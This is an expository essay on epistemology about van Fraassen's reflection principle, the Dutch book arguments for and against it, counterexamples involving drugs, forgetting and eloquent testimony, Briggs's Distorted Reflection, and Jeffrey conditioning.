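# Van Fraassen's reflection principle and self-trust in ideal reasoners

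## What the principle says and why van Fraassen held it

The reflection principle is a proposed rule of rational belief that links a person's current opinions to the opinions they may hold later. The philosopher of science Bas van Fraassen put it forward in his 1984 paper "Belief and the Will". Suppose a woman asks herself how likely rain is on Friday, assuming that by Thursday evening she will think it 70 percent likely. According to van Fraassen, her answer now should be 70 percent. Briggs, in *Distorted Reflection*, describes this as treating one's future self as an expert.

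Few philosophers accept the principle without exceptions. Rescorla (2023), in *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*, reports that most philosophers find it implausible, and Spohn (2023) treats it as common knowledge that it holds only under restrictions. It has still been hard to reject, because the argument for it closely resembles one that many of its critics use to defend the ordinary Bayesian rule for learning from evidence. Logicians and computer scientists later asked a related question about how far a formal reasoner can rely on conclusions it has yet to reach.

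### Credences, bets and sure losses

A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1, written P(A) for a claim A. The conditional probability P(A | B) is the credence in A supposing B is true. It equals P(A and B) divided by P(B) when P(B) is above zero. The expectation of an uncertain quantity is the average of its possible values, each weighted by its probability. For example, a ticket that has a 0.3 probability of paying $1 and otherwise pays nothing has an expectation of 30 cents.

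Conditionalization is the standard Bayesian rule for learning. A person who learns E, and nothing stronger, replaces their old credence in each claim A with their old conditional credence P(A | E).

Philosophers often defend such rules with arguments about betting. Someone with a credence of 0.3 in A should regard 30 cents as a fair price at which to buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if A is true. A Dutch book is a set of bets, each fair by the bettor's own credences, that together lose money however things turn out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* traces the idea to Frank Ramsey, and philosophers have since used it to argue that credences should obey the axioms of probability. David Lewis extended the method to changes of belief, showing that a person who plans to respond to evidence in some way other than conditionalization is open to a Dutch strategy. This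 is a plan for offering bets over time that together guarantee a loss, even though each is fair by the bettor's credences when it is offered.

### The principle and its weaker consequence

Write P_t(A) for the credence a person will have in A at a later time t. The 1984 principle is then

P(A | P_t(A) = r) = r,

whenever the supposition has a probability above zero. The outer P is the person's credence now. So the principle constrains present opinion alone, and a person can satisfy it or violate it tonight whatever happens tomorrow.

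A simpler condition follows. Suppose the later credence can take the values r₁, r₂ and so on up to rₙ. By the law of total probability, P(A) is the sum, over all these values, of P(A | P_t(A) = rᵢ) times P(P_t(A) = rᵢ). Reflection allows us to put rᵢ in place of the conditional credence, which gives

P(A) = Σ rᵢ · P(P_t(A) = rᵢ).

The right-hand side is the expectation of P_t(A), so present credence equals expected future credence. This is called the martingale condition, a term from the mathematics of fair games. Someone who meets it may be sure that their credence will change, but cannot expect it to rise or fall on average.

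The martingale condition does not imply Reflection. Suppose a man has credence 0.5 in A and expects it to change by tomorrow to either 0.2 or 0.8, with equal probability. He regards the change as noise and gives his later credence no weight, so his credence in A is 0.5 conditional on either value. His expected future credence is (0.5 × 0.2) + (0.5 × 0.8) = 0.5, which equals his current credence, so the martingale condition holds. But P(A | P_t(A) = 0.8) is 0.5, and Reflection requires it to be 0.8.

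### The horse race

Van Fraassen's original argument was that a person who violates the principle is open to a Dutch strategy. In his horse-race example, H is the claim that a certain horse will win, and E is the claim that the bettor's credence in H will be 1/3 shortly before the race. The bettor's current credences are P(E) = 0.4 and P(not-H and E) = 0.3, so P(not-H | E) is 3/4 and P(H | E) is 1/4, whereas Reflection requires P(H | E) to be 1/3. A bookie now sells the bettor three tickets, and makes one further offer if E turns out to be true.

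| Transaction | Price the bettor pays | Bettor receives if E is false | Bettor receives if E is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now: buys a ticket paying 1 if E is true and the horse loses | 0.30 | 0 | sells it on (last transaction) |
| Now: buys a ticket paying 3/4 if E is false | 0.45 | 3/4 | 0 |
| Now: buys a ticket paying 1/12 if E is true | 1/30 | 0 | 1/12 |
| Before the race, only if E is true: sells the ticket on the horse's losing | – | – | 2/3 |
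| Total | 47/60 | 3/4 | 3/4 |

Every price is fair by the bettor's credences at the time. The ticket on E's falsity, for instance, costs 3/4 times 0.6, which is 0.45. If E comes true, the bettor's credence that the horse will lose is now 2/3, so 2/3 is a fair price for selling a ticket that now pays 1 if the horse loses. Whether or not E comes true, the bettor has paid 47/60 and got back 45/60, a loss of 1/30, or about three cents on a one-dollar ticket, no matter who wins the race.

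That figure is the gap between the two valuations of the same ticket, 3/4 minus 2/3, multiplied by the probability of E. The same method works in general, including against the man with the noisy swings, even though he meets the martingale condition. A bookie who buys from him only when his credence has dropped to 0.2 can take 0.15 from him for certain.

The tickets have the same form as the ones in Lewis's argument, except that a claim about the bettor's own later credence replaces the evidence. Lewis's bookie can profit only from someone who has settled in advance on a deviant rule for handling evidence. The substitution removes that requirement, because E already fixes the price at which the bettor in the horse race will sell. Richard Pettigrew has argued that the bettor's loss in the horse race is really due to a hidden departure from conditionalization. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy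 replies that the strategy works against violators of Reflection whether or not they have any updating rule.

A more damaging objection, from Rescorla, is that the scheme works without fail only if the bookie learns the bettor's later credence without error. Suppose that the credence does come to 1/3 and the horse loses, but the bookie misreads the bettor and makes no offer for the ticket. The bettor then collects 1 and a further 1/12, and finishes 0.30 ahead. Once such mistakes are possible, Rescorla argues, a person who violates Reflection but obeys the probability axioms and conditionalization faces no sure loss, while someone who updates by a rule other than conditionalization still does. The bettor's loss is then no longer guaranteed, but by the bettor's own present reckoning, a bookie who makes few enough mistakes will still come out ahead on average.

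### Stating a credence as a commitment

Van Fraassen himself found the result puzzling. Nobody would trust another person in this way. If a sensible listener hears that a neighbour will be 90 percent confident in a horse, they will want to know how the neighbour's earlier tips did, and may well settle on a much lower figure. What people know about their own record may be no more flattering. It is unclear why an argument about bets should oblige them to defer to themselves in a way that would look gullible towards anyone else.

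Van Fraassen defended the principle with a view he called voluntarism. On this view, someone who says "rain seems 70 percent likely to me" takes a stand and becomes answerable for it, as a person does who makes a promise. If the sentence only described the speaker's state of mind, as a report of a headache does, a future credence would be one more psychological fact, and its reliability would be a statistical question. A man who promises to repay a loan on Friday and adds that he probably won't has undermined his promise, even if both statements are accurate. Someone similarly undermines their claim to manage their opinions rationally if they say that a proposition would deserve a credence of only 0.4 even if their own considered credence in it tomorrow were 0.7.

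The commitment leaves room for doubt, because van Fraassen separated credence from objective chance, the probability that belongs to events themselves, such as a loaded die's tendency to land on six. A promiser can admit that there is some chance of an accident on Thursday without weakening the promise. By Lewis's Principal Principle, a person's credence in A, supposing that the chance of A is r, should be r. The bettor may likewise think that, if his credence comes to be 1/3, the horse's chance of winning will be either 1/6 or 1/2, with each equally likely. The average is 1/3, so Reflection holds, even though he is certain that his credence will differ from the chance. But he can't expect his credence to be too high or too low on average.

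I think that last restriction undermines the comparison with promising. A promise covers only what is in the promiser's power. People can commit themselves to forming opinions with care, but careful people are sometimes overconfident, and making a commitment does not change how often their confident opinions come true. Voluntarism explains well why it sounds so odd to disown one's future judgement, but less well why the conditional credence should be exactly r.

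### The 1995 restatement

In *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens*, van Fraassen (1995) stopped relying on bets altogether. He held that Dutch book arguments rest on a model of decision that may well be too simple, and that an account of opinion should not have to take on the difficulties of decision theory. He kept the arguments as an aid to thought, and replaced the bookie with a weather forecaster.

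The forecaster, Piero, announces a chance of rain for the next day on the six o'clock news. He revises it as data come in overnight and announces the new figure at eight in the morning. He has also written a manual of his procedures. Suppose he announces 50 percent in the evening, but a reader works out from the manual that the morning figure will be below 20 percent whatever data come in overnight. His procedures are then plainly flawed. Listeners who must decide in the evening whether to plan for an umbrella want the best available estimate of his morning figure, and 50 percent can't be that estimate if the morning figure is certain to be below 20 percent.

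The defect can be measured in a cruder forecaster, who says "rain" when the probability is above two thirds and "some chance of rain" when it is between one third and two thirds. Suppose that on a hundred days he says "rain" in the evening and "some chance of rain" the next morning. His evening and morning forecasts can't both be accurate, because if it rains on fewer than two thirds of those days, the evening forecasts are wrong too often, and if it rains on more, the morning forecasts are too low.

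Van Fraassen draws from this a principle he calls General Reflection, which requires a person's present opinion about an event to lie within the range of opinions that, as far as they can now tell, they may come to have about it at a given later time. The principle covers vague credences ("at least twice as likely as not") as well as exact ones. He also finds a counterpart for people who simply believe or disbelieve things. If a person now leaves open a possibility that every opinion their policy allows them to reach will rule out, then in some circumstances a true belief is bound to give way to a false one whatever they observe in the meantime, which he calls a design flaw.

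General Reflection looks much weaker than the 1984 principle. The man who expects to swing to 0.2 or 0.8 seems to pass, since 0.5 lies comfortably between them. But van Fraassen applies it to expectations of every sort, and for exact credences this is enough to recover the original. Fix a number x and consider a quantity q. It is zero if the person's later credence in A is anything other than x. If the later credence is x, then q is 1 − x when A is true and −x when A is false. In betting terms, q is the profit on a one-dollar ticket on A that the person buys at price x, and buys only when x has become their fair price. When the later time comes, the person's expectation of q will be zero in every case. The range of foreseen expectations is therefore the single point zero, and the present expectation must be zero too:

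0 = (1 − x) · P(A and P_t(A) = x) − x · P(not-A and P_t(A) = x).

Rearranging gives P(A and P_t(A) = x) = x · P(P_t(A) = x), which is Reflection. The man with the swings fails this test. For x = 0.8 his present expectation of q is −0.15, the same 15 cents the bookie could take from him. Van Fraassen acknowledges that the statistician Michael Goldstein had formulated essentially the betting argument of "Belief and the Will" (1984), for an equivalent principle, in 1983.

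The derivation requires the person to know, at the later time, what their credence then is, an assumption van Fraassen states openly. Rescorla rejects this assumption in the setting of bets. A defence lawyer, for example, may be almost sure that his client is guilty but have convinced himself that he is not almost sure. Leaving out the bookie therefore removes the worry about whether one person can know another's credences, but not the worry about whether people know their own.

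Van Fraassen doubted that rationality requires people to change their opinions only by conditionalizing on evidence, and Reflection was part of his answer to what it does require. A Bayesian whose possible bodies of evidence exclude one another and cover every case automatically satisfies General Reflection, because P(A) is then a weighted average of the values of P(A | E) and must lie within their range. Conditionalization had long been prominent, and van Fraassen thought it implied Reflection, so he found it remarkable that nobody had raised the objections to Reflection earlier. Whether conditionalization does imply Reflection is disputed.

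The 1995 paper also gives voluntarism a firmer basis in a puzzle named after the philosopher G. E. Moore. "It will rain tomorrow, and I do not believe that it will" may be true, and a neighbour can believe it of the speaker, but the speaker cannot coherently assert it. Van Fraassen takes Reflection to rule out the same fault in matters of degree. By the equation above, a person's credence in "A is true and my credence in A will be x" can never exceed x. So nobody who satisfies Reflection can be 60 percent confident that both it will rain and they will tomorrow think rain only 30 percent likely. He suggests that the apparent arrogance of trusting oneself more than others may be "a logical illusion", produced by hearing a first-person commitment as a third-person prediction. He imagines asking someone to marry him and hearing that she fully intends to, and that such intentions lead to marriage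 in 78 percent of cases. Her statistics may be sound, but she has given him a prediction when he wanted a commitment.

### Ulysses and the two-part defence

The hardest cases for Reflection involve people who foresee that something will interfere with their judgement. Ulysses knows that steering towards the sirens' rocks would be disastrous, but he expects to believe, while he hears their song, that this course leads to peace and happiness. He seems to violate Reflection even though he seems prudent. Later writers added examples in which people take drugs or forget what they ate for dinner. Van Fraassen insists that he is defending the principle, not revising it. He argues that either Ulysses is not rational or he does not violate Reflection.

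Part of van Fraassen's defence is that a person who expects to be dead or in a coma at time t will have no credences then, and so satisfies Reflection trivially. He extends the point to disability. Words that someone mutters in their sleep, or repeats because a hypnotist planted them, do not express their opinion, however sincere they sound, so the principle does not apply to them. On this reading, Ulysses at the mast will have impulses but no considered view that his present self has to respect.

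The other part appeals to integrity. Van Fraassen imagines a scientist who discovers that materialism in philosophy results from a dietary deficiency, and that her own diet will lack the nutrient for the next five years. He thinks she should resolve to change her mind only for good reasons, rather than predict that she will become a materialist for no good reason. People make similar corrections in everyday matters. For example, those who forecast rain by the ache of their chilblains start to require a stronger ache once the condition worsens. If the deficiency also destroys her ability to make such corrections, she no longer controls her opinions, and hers counts as a case of disability. So in any supposed counterexample, either the person can correct for the influence and should resolve to do so, or the later state is not their opinion.

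This keeps the principle's wording but narrows what it covers. In the horse race, P_t(H) was whatever number governed the bettor's later buying and selling, and a bookie could profit from a drunken or drugged credence as easily as from a sober one. By 1995, a later credence counts only if the person now recognises it as a genuine opinion of their own. Richard Jeffrey had proposed limiting Reflection to changes of mind that the person regards as reasonable, and van Fraassen objected that this was a revision. The two proposals seem to me to differ mostly in that Jeffrey adds the restriction to the rule, while van Fraassen makes it part of what "opinion" means.

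The narrowed principle still applies to opinions affected by carelessness or ordinary error. Someone who foresees making errors can satisfy Reflection if the errors have no particular direction, but has to allow for any bias they foresee in one direction. Van Fraassen grants that a person may foresee failing at this through weakness, as people cheat on their taxes while thinking it wrong. He considers such lapses human and normally forgivable, but still irrational.

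The dilemma is least convincing for cases that fall between its two horns. Van Fraassen mentions a diner who, after an aperitif and a bottle or two of Bordeaux, speaks confidently of his ability to drive home. The diner is not hypnotised, and the opinion is recognisably his. Resolving beforehand to discount his later confidence may not help much, since the wine will also impair his ability to discount it. He would do better to hand over his car keys before dinner, acting on a present credence that differs from the one he expects to have at midnight.

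## When a person should not trust their future opinion

In *Diachronic Rationality*, Maher (1992) gives exact credences to a drinker much like the diner who should hand over his keys. The drinker is certain that after ten drinks he will be unable to drive safely but will be sure that he can. If he knows that he will have ten drinks tonight, willingly or not, Reflection requires him to be sure now, while sober, that he will be able to drive safely afterward. Other critics have described people whose later opinions are untrustworthy for different reasons.

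### The counterexamples

David Christensen imagined a drug, LSQ, that makes people 99 percent confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. A woman who is certain that she will soon take it knows that her credence will be 0.99, so Reflection requires her to have that credence now. But taking the drug is no evidence that she can fly. The assumption that her later confidence will depend on her evidence fails in this case.

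William Talbott's example involves only ordinary forgetting. A man eating spaghetti expects to forget tonight's dinner but to remember that he has spaghetti one evening in ten. His later credence that he ate spaghetti tonight will therefore be 0.10, so Reflection requires him to have that same credence now, while he is eating it. He will still reason well later, but without the evidence he has now.

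*Some Problems for Conditionalization and Reflection* (Arntzenius 2003, reprinted 2016) describes a traveller whom monks are taking to Shangri-La. A fair coin decides whether they go through the mountains or by sea. If they go by sea, the monks will replace the traveller's memories on arrival with memories of the mountains. The traveller is now on the mountain path and can see it, so her credence in the mountain route is 1. When she arrives, her credence will fall to 1/2. She will still have her memories, but she will no longer be able to tell that they are genuine, because she would have had similar ones either way.

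In Maher's other main example, a magician called Persi offers to tell a friend how a coin toss comes out. She is 90 percent confident that he knows. She also knows he is so eloquent that she will be certain of whatever he tells her. Reflection requires her to have a current credence of 1 in heads on the supposition that she will become certain of heads, but she has good reason to have a lower one. His report is useful evidence, though she will give it too much weight.

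Van Fraassen's two-part defence works better for some of these people than for others. He can say that LSQ produces no genuine opinion, and that Persi's friend should resolve to discount Persi's eloquence. His answer to the forgotten dinner is less clear. A credence of 0.10 is right for someone who remembers only how often he eats spaghetti, so the man has no fault to correct. But if ordinary forgetting counts as a disability, the principle will apply to very few of anyone's later opinions.

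### Whether the bookie's profit matters

A bookie could still plan a sure profit from these people, so anyone who thinks they are rational has to say what is wrong with the betting argument. Christensen answered that beliefs held at different times need not cohere. In his view, the bookie's profit shows that a person's earlier and later beliefs conflict, which is no worse than changing one's mind or disagreeing with someone else. A bookie can profit in the same way from two neighbours who disagree about a horse's chances, by buying a ticket from the less confident one and selling it to the other at a higher price.

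This answer also undermines Lewis's argument for conditionalization, which too relies on bets at different times. Skyrms (1993), in *A Mistake in Dynamic Coherence Arguments?*, replies that coherence over time is a property of a strategy for revising beliefs rather than of a pair of credences. A person has such a strategy at a single time, so it can be faulty before any belief has changed. Briggs adds that people could not plan or draw inferences if their earlier and later selves had no more reason to agree than two strangers.

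Maher argues that a person who looks ahead won't take the first bet. Suppose the drinker thinks it 50 percent likely that he will have the ten drinks. A bookie offers him a bet on which he loses 1 if he stays sober, wins 2 if he drinks and can't drive safely, and loses 2 if he drinks and can. His present credences give this bet an expected gain of 1/2. If he gets drunk, the bookie offers him a second bet, which pays 1 if he can drive safely and costs him 3 if he can't. He accepts it, so he loses 1 overall whether or not he drinks. But he can work this out beforehand, so he will refuse the first bet. Briggs thinks that Skyrms has answered Maher's objection. Maher accepts that the objection counts equally against Lewis's argument for conditionalization, and denies that rationality always requires conditionalization.

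He also rejects van Fraassen's comparison with a broken promise. A man who tells a woman that he might not keep his marriage vow doubts that he will honour a commitment. The drinker has no such doubt, because he expects to act on whatever credence he has at the time. He is more like a man who says it would be foolish to decide to marry her, which casts no doubt on his integrity.

It can even be rational to seek out an opinion one distrusts. Suppose a bet on a coin pays $1 for a correct call and costs $2 for a wrong one. A pill that makes someone certain of heads or tails at random would lead them to make a bet with an expected loss of 50 cents. Someone who followed Reflection would expect a sure gain of $1, and so would take the pill. Talking to Persi also leads to unjustified certainty, but by Maher's figures the resulting bet wins 90 percent of the time. Its expected gain is (0.9 × $1)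 − (0.1 × $2), or 70 cents, so Persi's friend should listen to him.

Mitchell Green and Christopher Hitchcock were more conciliatory. They argued that Reflection correctly describes "Rational Joe", a mildly idealized reasoner who corrects his mistakes when he notices them and expects to keep doing so. Joe knows he will sometimes overrate his evidence, but he expects to underrate it by as much on average.

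Reflection requires Joe's errors to balance among the occasions when he is 80 percent confident, and separately among those when he is 20 percent confident. The man with the noisy swings to 0.2 or 0.8 expects his errors to balance overall, but this secures only the martingale condition. Balance at each level of confidence is much less likely, because a person who errs at random will tend to have overrated the evidence when they are unusually confident.

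Briggs raises a different objection, that the people in the counterexamples need only think they might lapse, and it is hardly irrational to admit that. Most people can't meet Joe's standard, and they would be unwise to trust themselves as if they did.

### Qualified Reflection

Briggs's own proposal is to keep Reflection, but only for people who are certain of two things about every body of evidence B that they might receive:

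- They will conditionalize, so their later credence in A given B will be the same as their present one. In symbols, P(P_t(A | B) = P(A | B)) = 1.
- They will accept B as evidence only if it is true, so P(B | P_t(B) = 1) = 1.

Briggs also assumes that these people know their present credences, that they will receive exactly one of the possible bodies of evidence, and that they can reasonably be certain that conditionalization is the right way to update.

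The rest of the proof is mostly averaging. Suppose a gardener will find that her barometer has fallen, that it is steady but the swallows are flying low, or that neither is the case. Her credence in rain is 0.7 given either of the first two findings and 0.2 given the third. If she ends up at 0.7, she must have learned one of the first two. Because her evidence is sure to be true, supposing that she learned it amounts to supposing that it is true. Her present credence in rain, on the supposition that she will end up at 0.7, is therefore a weighted average of 0.7 and 0.7, which is 0.7. The same reasoning works for any number of possible findings and any value of r.

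Each counterexample violates one of the conditions. The woman who expects to take LSQ can't be certain that she will conditionalize if the drug only inflates her confidence. If it plants false grounds for the belief, such as a memory of flying yesterday, she can't be certain that her evidence will be true. The spaghetti eater, the traveller to Shangri-La and Persi's friend all fail the condition about conditionalizing.

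Maher had raised a difficulty for any restriction of this kind when discussing Jeffrey's proposal to limit the principle to "reasonable" changes of mind. If a change is reasonable because of its cause, such as testimony rather than a drug, counterexamples like Persi return. If a change is reasonable because the person regards it as learning, nobody could violate the restricted principle, since Maher defines learning as a change that satisfies Reflection. Briggs avoids this circularity by defining good changes in terms of conditionalization. The qualified principle still adds no new requirement, because anyone who meets its conditions but violates it has already broken the axioms of probability.

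### Correcting for expected error

Hardly anyone is certain that they will always conditionalize on true evidence. For everyone else, Briggs offers a corrected equation, called Distorted Reflection:

P(A | P_t(A) = r) = r − D_r.

D_r is the amount by which a person expects r to be too high, on the supposition that their credence will be r. To calculate it, they consider each body of evidence B that might lie behind the later credence, and take an average:

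D_r = Σ [r − P(A | B and P_t(A) = r)] · P(B | P_t(A) = r).

Persi's friend will become certain of heads only if Persi reports heads. There is a 90 percent chance that he knows the result, and if he is guessing, he will still be right half the time, so his report supports a credence of 0.95. Her future credence of 1 will be too high by 0.05 (D₁ = 0.05). Her current credence in heads, given that she will become certain of it, should therefore be 1 − 0.05, or 0.95. Maher's figure was 0.9 because he left out the correct guesses.

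Briggs then changes the story so that Persi talks faster when he is guessing. One in ten of his reports of heads is fast and supports a credence in heads of only 0.5, while the rest are slow and support a credence of 1. His friend will be certain of heads either way. Her credence exceeds what the evidence supports by an average of (0.5 × 0.1) + (0 × 0.9), which is again 0.05, so the answer doesn't depend on how finely she divides up the evidence.

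With LSQ, D_r is 0.99 minus the woman's present credence if no possible evidence could justify a credence of 0.99 and her later credence has no bearing on whether she can fly. The equation then returns her present credence, so she should ignore the drug. Briggs also considers a version in which a credence of 0.99 would be justified by one very unlikely event, God descending from the clouds to announce that she can fly. If the woman thought the announcement and the drug equally likely, and both improbable, her conditional credence would be about 0.5.

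Distorted Reflection follows from the probability axioms, and Briggs compares it to Bayes's theorem, which also breaks a hard calculation into easier parts. To use the formula, people have to estimate how unreliable they are, so a man who badly underestimates Persi's charm will put in the wrong numbers and get a poor answer.

### Incoherence and self-doubt

Briggs still has to explain why the bookie profits from people who are doing nothing wrong. Briggs starts by distinguishing between believing both A and not-A, which is incoherent, and believing that one has both beliefs. Someone who believes the second may have consistent beliefs, because a person can believe a contradiction. Briggs calls this suspicion that one's own beliefs are or will be incoherent "self-doubt."

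To distinguish incoherence from self-doubt, Briggs takes the bets that a person's actual credences lead them to make and asks what those bets would pay in every possible world, including worlds where the person has other credences. If the bets lose in all of them, the person is incoherent. If they lose only in worlds where the person's credences would support making them, the fault may be mere self-doubt.

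In the horse race from van Fraassen's argument, suppose that the bettor's credence in the horse does not become 1/3, so he makes only the first three bets and loses on them. The same three tickets would leave him ahead in a possible world where his credence does become 1/3 and the horse loses. In that world he would also have sold one of the tickets before the race, but since that sale is not among the bets he has actually made, his bets can win, and his fault is self-doubt.

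In Lewis's argument for conditionalization, E is instead evidence. Briggs follows Lewis in assuming that people never mistake their evidence, and so counts only worlds where what the bettor learned is true. If the bettor learns that E is false, worlds where E is true no longer count, and the bets lose in all the others. A person who violates conditionalization is therefore incoherent, while one who violates Reflection only suspects that they will fail to conditionalize.

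Mahtani (2012), in *Diachronic Dutch Books*, objects that this depends on the bettor not knowing his own later credence. If he does know it, it becomes part of his evidence and rules out the world in which he came out ahead. In her version of the spaghetti example, a woman suspects, but is not certain, that she will forget what she ate for dinner. She knows that someone will offer her a bet on it tomorrow, which will reveal her credence to her. By Briggs's test she is now incoherent, although the only change is that she will know her own credence.

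Briggs replied to Mahtani that the woman is incoherent, because a coherent person must be certain that they will conditionalize, and conditionalizing by luck isn't enough. Mahtani thinks this standard is too high. Suppose a chess master tells a spectator that one of the players can force checkmate in two moves. The spectator quickly and correctly works out which player it is, but isn't quite sure of her reasoning. It would be odd to call her incoherent. Mahtani concludes that either both betting arguments succeed or both fail.

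Her objection to Briggs's test seems to succeed, but there are other ways to separate the arguments. Rescorla's point about bookies who misread the bettor does not rely on the test. In *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency*, Mahtani proposes that a set of bets shows incoherence only if it would lose under any interpretation of the claims involved. On that standard, the argument for the probability axioms succeeds and the one for Reflection fails. She leaves open whether there is a successful argument for conditionalization.

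### Whether either rule implies the other

Van Fraassen claimed in 1995 that conditionalization implies Reflection, which would make it very difficult to give up only one of them. Weisberg (2007), in *Conditionalization, Reflection, and Self-Knowledge*, argues that neither implies the other. According to Briggs, Weisberg shows that van Fraassen confused the opinions a person might reach with the opinions they think they might reach. Someone who always conditionalizes may violate Reflection because they wrongly suspect that they won't conditionalize. A person can also satisfy Reflection, fully expecting to conditionalize, and later fail to do so because they misjudge their evidence.

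Weisberg grants that the rules can be connected, but he says that the ways of doing so rest on poor assumptions about how well people know their own minds. Briggs's proof does assume that people know their own present credences. In *Superconditioning*, Huttegger (2024) proves a different kind of link, that a change from one set of credences to any of several possible later ones can be represented as conditionalization if and only if a general form of Reflection connects them. This result concerns how to model a change, and it doesn't settle what the person thinks will happen. But it implies that no description of the evidence could make the foreseen drop from near certainty about the spaghetti to 0.10 a case of learning.

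### The small-town scientist

Briggs's theory also has a consequence that many readers may dislike. In an example adapted from Luc Bovens, a scientist at a small-town university has apparently strong evidence for a groundbreaking hypothesis. She knows that most scientists in her position come to doubt their discoveries, with good reason, within three months, so she suspects that her credence will fall to 0.01. Reflection tells her to lower it now, but one might object that expecting evidence against a hypothesis is different from having it.

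Briggs sides with Reflection here, provided that the scientist expects to conditionalize on true evidence. Suppose her credence is 0.9, and she thinks it 80 percent likely to fall to 0.01. Even if she will otherwise become certain of the hypothesis, her expected future credence is only (0.8 × 0.01) + (0.2 × 1), or about 0.21. She can't stay at 0.9 unless she thinks something will go wrong with her later judgement. If she already has grounds to think the coming evidence will mislead her, a good conditionalizer would still have those grounds in three months, and they should keep her credence from falling as far as 0.01. Briggs allows that scientists may have practical reasons to be bolder than their evidence warrants, since confidence can help a career.

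In other cases, whether a person should trust their future opinion depends on how they view the change ahead. Briggs imagines an agnostic who is considering a doctorate at William James University, where the professors think people may choose what to believe. He expects that studying there would raise his credence in God to 0.90. He should follow Reflection if he thinks the university would teach him to notice evidence that he now misses, but not if he thinks it would corrupt his standards. He may well expect some of both, which would put him in much the same position as Persi's friend.

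### Memory and the direction of trust

Van Fraassen's later principle, General Reflection, also fails when a person expects to forget something. Halpern (2018), in *Sleeping Beauty Reconsidered*, proves that it holds for reasoners who always know the time and never forget anything. But suppose someone has just seen a coin land heads and knows that in a year they will have forgotten the result. Their credence in heads is 1 now, and the only credence they can foresee having then is 1/2. Their present credence therefore lies outside the range of their foreseeable ones, which the principle does not allow. Halpern notes that people and computers both have limited memories, so forgetting is normal.

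Someone who forgets nothing may still have reason to distrust their future opinion if they won't know the time. In an example that Arntzenius credits to John Collins, a prisoner has two clocks, one an hour ahead of the other, and thinks each equally likely to be right. The lights will go out at midnight if a fair coin landed heads, so they will be on at 11:30 either way. If the slower clock is right, the clocks will then read 11:30 and 12:30. Because the lights are still on, the prisoner will rule out the possibility that the faster clock is right and the coin landed heads. That leaves three of four equally likely combinations of clock and coin, and lowers his credence in heads to 1/3. If the faster clock is right, the clocks will read 10:30 and 11:30, and his credence will still be 1/2. His present credence is 1/2, but his expected credence at 11:30 is 5/12. Halpern doesn't count this as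 a failure of reflection, because he requires only that the present credence be some weighted average of the possible future ones.

Spohn's solution is that people should defer to whichever of their two opinions, earlier or later, they consider better placed. The man at dinner should keep his present credence, even supposing that it will later be 0.10. If tomorrow he finds a note recording that he was certain, he should become certain again. Spohn's rule also explains the mistake of someone who guesses that a dentist's appointment is on Wednesday while thinking that they were sure yesterday, before forgetting, that it was on Tuesday.

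The rule is less helpful when a change is partly for the better and partly for the worse. If Persi's friend treated her later opinion as inferior and kept her present one, her credence in heads would stay at 0.5, when it should be 0.95. Spohn suggests splitting such a change into steps, but he has no general method for a person who forgets some things and then learns others. That person would have to work out what they would have believed if they had learned the new things without forgetting the old. Briggs's correction covers such cases in principle, but it requires the same difficult estimate.

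### Where the two sides still differ

Van Fraassen and his critics agree that the woman who expects to take the drug LSQ should not become more confident that she can fly, but they disagree about why. Van Fraassen would say that the confidence the drug produces is not her opinion, while Briggs would say that it is, and that she should correct for it. Huttegger's *In Defense of Reflection* takes a position between them, treating the principle as a requirement on anyone who considers their own updating rational.

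A deeper disagreement is about what makes a change of opinion rational. Briggs judges every later credence by conditionalization, and concedes that the qualified principle can't accommodate an education that gives a student good reason to question that rule. One of Maher's examples supports van Fraassen's doubt that conditionalization is the only rational way to change one's mind. A person who has no idea what the square root of 289 is may expect to settle on a number after enough thought, and may trust whatever number that is. This change of opinion satisfies Reflection, and Maher counts it as learning, even though the person has no new evidence to conditionalize on.

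## Jeffrey's alternative to updating on certain evidence

The person who works out the square root of 289 changes their mind without observing anything. Richard Jeffrey, an American philosopher of probability, thought that conditionalization often fails to fit ordinary observation too. Someone who conditionalizes on E becomes certain of E, and no later use of the rule can make them less certain of it. People seldom see or hear anything that justifies so much confidence.

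Suppose an antiques dealer glances at a chair in a dim saleroom and becomes fairly sure that it is mahogany. A defender of conditionalization may say that she became certain of how the chair looked. But she may have no words for that look, and no earlier credences about what it would indicate. In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms thinks that anyone who insists that experience always supplies a suitable proposition must either credit experience with extraordinary powers or fall back into scepticism.

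### Jeffrey's rule

In 1965 Jeffrey proposed a more general rule, now known as Jeffrey conditioning. Let A be the claim that the chair is mahogany, and B the claim that it will sell for more than $1,000. If experience moves the dealer's credence in A to a new value, her new credence in B should be

P_new(B) = P(B | A) · P_new(A) + P(B | not-A) · P_new(not-A).

Suppose P(B | A) is 0.9, P(B | not-A) is 0.2, and her credence in A starts at 0.5. Her credence in B is then (0.9 × 0.5) + (0.2 × 0.5) = 0.55. If the glance raises her credence in A to 0.8, her credence in B rises to (0.9 × 0.8) + (0.2 × 0.2) = 0.76. If it had raised her credence in A to 1, her credence in B would have risen to 0.9, as under conditionalization.

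Jeffrey's rule preserves the martingale condition if the changes in credence in A satisfy it. Suppose that before looking, the dealer thinks the glance is equally likely to leave her credence in A at 0.8 or at 0.2. Her credence in B would rise to 0.76 in the first case and fall to 0.34 in the second. These average to 0.55, her present credence in B.

Jeffrey's rule applies only if the experience does not change the conditional credences. If the dealer also notices that the chair has a broken leg, she will no longer be 90 percent confident of a high price given that it is mahogany, and the formula will give the wrong answer.

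The order of experiences can also make a difference. Suppose that after the glance, a colleague's remark leaves her 60 percent confident of a high price. By Jeffrey's rule, her credence in mahogany drops from 0.8 to about 0.70. If the remark comes first and leaves her at 0.6, and the glance then takes mahogany to 0.8, her credence in a high price ends at about 0.78 rather than 0.6. This is less troubling than it looks, because the remark can hardly be the same evidence in both orders. It lowers her credence in a high price from 0.76 in the first and raises it from 0.55 in the second. The order stops mattering if we describe each experience by how much it multiplies the odds. The glance, for example, multiplies the odds on mahogany by four.

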